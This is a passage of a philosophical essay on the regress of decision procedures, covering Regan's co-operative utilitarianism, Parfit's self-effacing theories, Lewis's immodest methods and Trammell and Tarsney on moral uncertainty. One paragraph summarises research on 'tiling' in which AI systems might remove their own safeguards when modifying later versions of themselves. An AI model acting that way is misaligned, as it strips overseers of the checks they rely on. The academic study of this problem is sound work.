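Regan then argues that no consequentialist theory can be perfect. A perfect theory would guarantee that the agents who satisfied it, however many there were, produced the best possible consequences, including the consequences of their deliberation. A theory that requires only acts can't do this, because it isn't adaptable. If a theory requires anything more than acts, a telepath could respond to the extra requirement by blowing up Macy's.

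The earlier impossibility proof can still apply to a theory that drops its extra requirements whenever they would do harm. If the telepath would punish any requirement beyond pushing or not pushing, the theory would require only acts whenever he was watching, and the proof would apply to those cases.

Regan thinks CU comes close enough to perfection, because telepaths are rare and little is lost when co-ordination isn't worth the effort. He adds that CU in theory requires agents only to have certain beliefs, not to do the work of discovering them. This last point is a weak reply to the worry about effort, since real people have to find out somehow who is willing to co-operate. His better reply is that in practice they would use a much simpler procedure.

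He also believes CU comes closer to perfection than any theory that requires only acts, but he can't prove it because the two kinds of theory fail in different cases. An act-utilitarian can in principle satisfy AU without using any method, so no telepath can make it harmful to satisfy AU itself. But in practice she needs rules of thumb, and a telepath could just as easily object to those or to her intention to satisfy AU.

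Regan refuses to rely on common sense to settle when people should stop deliberating, because he has rejected Mackie's claim that act-utilitarians would obviously both push. He says only that common sense can help followers of CU as much as it can help anyone else. He thinks no theory can deal completely adequately with when to abandon its own decision procedures.

### Theories that advise against their own use

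CU can direct Whiff not to apply CU, which might seem contradictory. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines a similar charge against consequentialism in general. Suppose everyone always tried to make the outcome as good as possible. People would seldom act on their love for particular people or their desire to do their work well, although much of their happiness comes from acting on such desires. They might also convince themselves that killing someone they hated would be for the best. The outcome could then be worse than if they had other motives, even if each person always did the best act available.

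Consequentialism wouldn't fail by its own standard in this case, because it would imply that people should have the other motives. Parfit writes that "C does not condemn itself", where C is consequentialism.

A theory is *self-effacing* if it tells people to believe some other theory. For example, consequentialism might tell people to believe that theft is wrong in itself if they would then steal less, with better results. Parfit doubts that consequentialism would tell everyone to forget consequentialism. If everyone did, and circumstances changed so that the replacement belief became disastrous, nobody would remember why people had adopted it. He suggests that a few people should continue to believe the original theory and keep evidence of how the others came to change their minds.

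Henry Sidgwick accepted that a utilitarian might have to keep some of her morality secret. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" consequentialism, because it treats most people like the natives in a colony. Williams also argued that a wholly self-effacing theory would no longer have any effect. Parfit replied that people's new beliefs, and the good results of those beliefs, would still be effects of their earlier belief in the theory.

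Whether a self-effacing theory could be correct depends on what morality is. If moral theories can be true in the way that ordinary factual claims are, the best theory to believe might not be the true one. But some philosophers regard morality as a social product and accept John Rawls's publicity condition, on which a theory is acceptable only if everyone ought to accept and openly acknowledge it. On that view, a self-effacing theory can't be acceptable. Parfit leaves the question open.

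Parfit also has a counterpart to Regan's telepath, a Satan who knows which moral theory is best and ensures that believing it has bad effects by that theory's own standard. If the best theory forbids deception, for instance, its believers deceive people more. This is a reason to avoid believing the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is mistaken. He contrasts this with a *directly self-defeating* theory, where the bad effects come from people following the theory and might therefore refute it.

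CU is harder to defend in this way than the consequentialism Parfit describes. Someone who abandons ordinary consequentialism because this has the best results does what consequentialism requires. CU, however, requires using the procedure itself. If Whiff avoids the procedure because of the telepath, he doesn't satisfy CU at the first level, and if he runs it, doing what CU requires leads to the explosion. But the explosion depends on an unusual fact about the world, so the case lies between Satan's interference and direct self-defeat. CU's two instructions don't contradict each other, because they concern different choices, but Whiff can't follow both.

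### Methods that recommend themselves

A procedure might also imply that a rival is more accurate. David Lewis considered this problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) for inductive methods, which determine how strongly to believe a hypothesis given some evidence. People can use an inductive method to estimate almost anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank one another, where readers would already have to know which magazine to read to find out which one to read.

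Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Someone who trusts a method that isn't immodest thereby has a reason to switch to another. Lewis therefore thinks immodesty is necessary for "stable trust". This requirement resembles the survival test for a settled recommendation, applied to a whole method. But immodesty isn't sufficient, since a fortune-teller who uses her crystal ball to check its own reliability could get a favorable answer even if the ball is unreliable.

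Lewis's requirement doesn't apply to self-effacing theories. If a magazine warned that a telepath would attack its readers, they would have a reason to stop reading it, but not to doubt its toaster reviews. If it instead reported that a rival's reviews were more accurate, they would have a reason to doubt the magazine's own reviews. Whiff's telepath shows that running CU can be harmful, but doesn't show that CU is wrong about which plan is best.

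Lewis tried to use his requirement to choose among a family of methods described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible outcomes. Suppose someone has drawn one black marble from an urn containing only black and white marbles. If λ is 2, she adds one imaginary black marble and one imaginary white one, and gives the next marble a 2/3 chance of being black. If λ is 0, she adds nothing and is certain that the next marble will be black.

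Lewis proved that, on one standard measure of accuracy and for any given sample, exactly one of these methods is immodest. This seemed to settle which method to use, but when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0, which gives certainty on almost no evidence. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested reconsidering his other assumptions, such as the measure of accuracy.

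In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, Stephen Spielman replied that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence already rules out. With this change, all of Carnap's methods are immodest whatever the evidence. The requirement therefore no longer favours the unreasonable method, but it also doesn't help anyone choose among the others.

Adam Elga raised a related problem about disagreement in 2010. Suppose you follow the rule of moving your opinions towards those of people who are as well informed and reliable as you. If some of them reject this rule, following it seems to require you to lose confidence in it. Elga concluded that fundamental rules "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness" (quoted in Christian Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress*, 2019).

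Elga argues that a fundamental rule would give conflicting advice without an exemption for itself. A magazine can't coherently tell readers to buy one toaster and also to follow a rival magazine that recommends a different one. He thinks the exemption isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental rule needs it.

David Christensen, who defends giving weight to other people's disagreement, resists the exemption. He accepts that someone with good reason to doubt her own rule may be unable to meet every ideal of rationality at once.

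It also seems possible to avoid conflicting advice without being dogmatic. Lewis requires only that no rival have a higher estimated accuracy, so a person can seriously doubt her method and still keep it if she doubts the alternatives even more. Titelbaum's thesis is stricter, since it forbids any false belief about what rationality requires.

### Agents who could change their successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent who could modify her later self would not want to. They call properties that persist because the agent doesn't want to change them *tiling* properties, and they are mainly concerned with AI systems that might remove their own safeguards. Causal decision theory doesn't tile if the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, because she would prefer to become someone who takes only one box.

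Their proofs concern updateless decision theory and assume that problems are fair. This excludes the telepath, because he responds to how an agent thinks. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, since an environment could penalize any agent who left herself unchanged.

An agent who chooses her whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify herself, because she can choose a plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification. She also doesn't have to trust any later decision. An agent who chooses each act separately has to trust her later decisions, and she can fail to co-ordinate with herself. Suppose she chooses twice between a red button and a green one, and forgets the first choice before making the second. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If she thinks there is less than a one-third chance that her other choice is green,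 she presses red.

This is Regan's problem again, with one agent in both roles, and it gives her a reason to become the kind of agent who chooses a whole plan. Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such problems don't arise. Their most ambitious theorem concerns an agent who knows only that the same procedure will produce her later acts, not which acts they will be. She must still estimate the value of those acts to be at least as high as she would if she had already found the best ones. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They have conjectured how to extend the result to realistic agents with logical uncertainty, but have not proved it.

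### Uncertainty all the way up

An agent may also be unsure which procedure is correct, even if running one takes no time or effort. Suppose Whiff is 40% confident in a moral theory that requires him to push and 30% confident in each of two theories that require him to hold back. One rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the most probable theory, so he should push. Another, My Favourite Option, is to do the act most likely to be permissible, so he should hold back. A third rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, where an act's choiceworthiness is how much reason there is to do it.

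Whiff may be unsure which of these rules is correct, and also unsure how to handle that uncertainty. Because he can always doubt the rule he is using, levels arise here too, whereas Regan's arose because deliberation can have bad effects.

Philip Trammell proved that under certain conditions the values of Whiff's acts nevertheless converge as he ascends these levels. The conditions are:

- Whiff gives credence to only finitely many rules.
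- All values are on a common *cardinal* scale, so that he can compare the sizes of differences between them.
- Every rule is complete, which means that it gives each act a value whatever the values at the level below.
- Every rule is compromising. If the values at the level below disagree about an act, the rule gives it a value strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.
- Every rule is continuous, so that small changes in the values at one level make only small changes at the next.
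- The same rule is correct at every level, so Whiff has the same credences in the rules each time.

Suppose Whiff thinks two moral theories are equally likely. Pushing is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other, while holding back is worth 4 on both. At each level he also gives equal credence to two rules. The first averages the values at the level below, weighted by their probabilities. The second is more cautious and takes the midpoint between that average and the lowest value.

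| Level | Higher value of pushing | Lower value of pushing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theories | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First level of rules | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 3.75 | 3.125 | 0.625 |
| Third | 3.44 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 3.36 | 3.32 | 0.04 |

At the first level of rules, the average is 5 and the midpoint between 5 and 0 is 2.5. Whiff then applies both rules to these two numbers, and repeats this with each new pair. Each step divides the gap between the two values by four. One-third of the higher value plus two-thirds of the lower one is always 10/3, so both values approach 10/3, or about 3.33.

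The two rules give different answers at the first level, where pushing is worth 5 under one and 2.5 under the other, and holding back is worth 4. From the second level on, holding back is better under both. If holding back were worth 3.3, the rules would give different answers through the third level, and pushing would be better under both from the fourth level on. If it were worth exactly 10/3, the two acts would be equally good, but Whiff could never find this out by applying the rules level by level and would need a proof like the one just given.

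So Whiff doesn't have to know which rule is correct, but he has to know his credences in all the rules and what each rule implies, and he may have to do a lot of calculation. If the calculation takes too much time or effort, he again faces Regan's question of whether it is worth doing.

### When the values do not converge

Suppose instead that Whiff gives credence to one rule that takes the lowest value from the level below and another that takes the highest. Neither rule is compromising. Pushing is worth 0 under one and 10 under the other at the first level and every later level, so the gap never shrinks.

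A single uncompromising rule can cause a different problem. Suppose Whiff is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in taking the lowest value. The second rule always gives pushing a value of 0. The averaging rule gives it 5 at first, and this value falls by 1% at each level, to 4.95, then about 4.90. By the 24th level, holding back scores higher even under averaging. The values converge to 0, so Whiff would hold back even if that were worth only 0.01. This much influence seems implausible for a 1% doubt.

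Trammell acknowledges both difficulties. He notes that the gap can still close if compromising levels keep recurring, even if far apart. But this helps only someone who can rule out uncompromising rules at those levels, and Trammell doesn't feel able to rule them out completely.

The conditions about continuity and using the same rule at every level prevent another failure, in which the gap might shrink from 10 to 7.5, then 6.25, and so on, approaching 5 but never going below it. Trammell shows that Whiff can do without these conditions if he continues to further levels that come after all the finite ones. He can use rules at those levels to compromise between the remaining values, provided he gives credence to only finitely many rules at each level. This may be acceptable as a definition of what Whiff ought to do, but he would be even less able to carry it out.

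### Why convergence needs a cardinal scale

If the rules only ranked Whiff's acts, one rule might put pushing first and another holding back. The only ranking between these is a tie, so the gap between them could not close gradually. But on a cardinal scale there is always another value between 5 and 2.5, and it makes sense to say that one gap is a quarter the size of another.

The scale also has to stay the same from one level to the next. William MacAskill gave an example in which it doesn't. Suppose Whiff has a credence of 18/23 in a moral theory on which pushing is worth 0 and holding back 1, and 5/23 in a theory on which pushing is worth 4 and holding back 0. He also has a credence of 18/23 in the rule of averaging the values and 5/23 in the rule of averaging their square roots.

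| | Pushing | Holding back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average the values** | 20/23 | 18/23 | 2/23 in favour of pushing |
| **Average the square roots** | 10/23 | 18/23 | 8/23 in favour of holding back |

The second difference is four times the first. If Whiff rescales the numbers so that the first difference is 1, the averaging rule assigns 1 to pushing and 0 to holding back, while the square-root rule assigns 0 to pushing and 4 to holding back. This is the original problem with the two acts swapped. If he rescales at every level, the acts will keep swapping forever.

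Trammell replies that Whiff shouldn't rescale, because each number is supposed to represent how choiceworthy the act would be if Whiff knew the rule was correct. Trammell also excludes the square-root rule because its results depend on the choice of units. Using units a quarter of the size multiplies the values by four but their square roots by only two.

Trammell thinks there is such a scale mainly because people seem able to compare differences between options. Someone choosing between a good doctor, a very slightly worse one and no doctor at all can see that the first two options are closer together than the last two. He adds that if we already think the regress must have a solution, we have some reason to accept a cardinal scale because it provides one. This second argument is weak if there are other solutions.

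### A rule that applies to people who doubt it

Tarsney objects that Trammell's conditions exclude too much. My Favourite Theory isn't compromising, My Favourite Option doesn't seem to produce cardinal values, and many moral theories are incomplete or have no cardinal scale. He also considers Andrew Sepielli's suggestion that people can act on a rule as long as they don't consciously feel uncertain about it. For example, a guitarist can play a familiar chord without hesitation even though she wouldn't bet her life on the fingering. But Sepielli admits that while this explains how people manage to act, it doesn't explain why acting is any less reckless.

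Tarsney instead argues that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about it. Otherwise, someone unsure whether a norm permitted her act would need a higher norm that permitted acting despite her uncertainty. If she was reasonably unsure at every level, she would never be permitted to do anything. Tarsney considers this unacceptable, even for an idealised agent who can reason without limit.

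He also makes a simpler argument, which is that whatever rationality requires applies to everyone, including people who aren't sure that rationality requires it.

He proposes the *enkratic principle*, a norm that requires people to choose in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. His simple example of applying it under uncertainty is the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. To follow this rule, Whiff must know how likely he thinks each moral theory is and how much is at stake on each, but he needn't even believe that the rule is the right way to combine them.

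One objection is that Whiff might have excellent arguments against the rule, and it seems odd to say that rationality requires him to act on his beliefs about morality but ignore his beliefs about rationality. Tarsney answers that rational choices should fit a person's beliefs about the things that matter, such as whether an act will hurt someone. He thinks being rational matters only because it generally helps people do what they have most reason to do. He accepts that his view gives no guidance to someone who is unsure about rationality itself.

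The regress could still return under this principle. If two acts tie for the highest expected choiceworthiness and the principle only forbids worse acts, Whiff needs another rule to choose between them. Tarsney therefore adds that any act is permitted if no alternative has greater expected choiceworthiness.

Units are a harder problem. Whiff may not know how much of one theory's value equals a given amount of another's. Tarsney suggests treating each possible conversion as a separate version of the theory and giving each version some credence. This assumes that all the versions share one scale of choiceworthiness, and he admits he isn't entirely sure they do. His objection to Trammell's cardinal scale therefore also applies to this form of his own answer.

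Tarsney prefers a version that needs only comparisons of better and worse. It forbids an act if some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given degree of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one. In Whiff's example, pushing has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and holding back is sure to be worth 4. Pushing is more likely to reach 10 and holding back is more likely to reach 4, so this version alone permits both.

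### Simply following the true theory

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the whole hierarchy. They think people ought to do what the true moral theory requires given their non-moral beliefs, no matter how uncertain they are about that theory. Weatherson agrees with Tarsney that any account eventually imposes a standard that someone could sincerely reject. He would prefer a standard about what is valuable to one about how to resolve moral uncertainty.

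This view avoids the regress, but Tarsney shows that its implications can be hard to accept. Suppose eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and slightly better for the person who eats it. On this view, someone with compelling arguments that eating it is almost certainly a serious wrong ought to eat it anyway. Similarly, if utilitarianism were true, rationality would forbid a woman to favour her family even if she was justifiably certain that she had most reason to do so. Defenders can reply that what matters is doing right, not acting consistently with one's mistaken moral beliefs. Tarsney's objection is strongest against their further claim that no important sense of "ought" depends on moral beliefs.

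In the example where pushing is worth 10 or 0 and holding back is worth 4, the three answers can lead Whiff to different acts.

| Answer | What Whiff should do | What he has to know to follow it deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend the levels until the values converge | Hold back, because pushing approaches 3.33 | His credences in the moral theories and in the rules at every level, and all their values on one scale |
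| Maximise expected choiceworthiness, whatever he believes about that rule | Push, because its expected value is 5 | His credences in the moral theories, and their values on one scale |
| Follow the true moral theory | Push if the first theory is true, and hold back if the second is | Which moral theory is true |

Whiff could satisfy the last answer by luck, just as he could satisfy AU by tossing a coin. But to follow it deliberately, he would need to know which moral theory is true, which is what he was unsure about.
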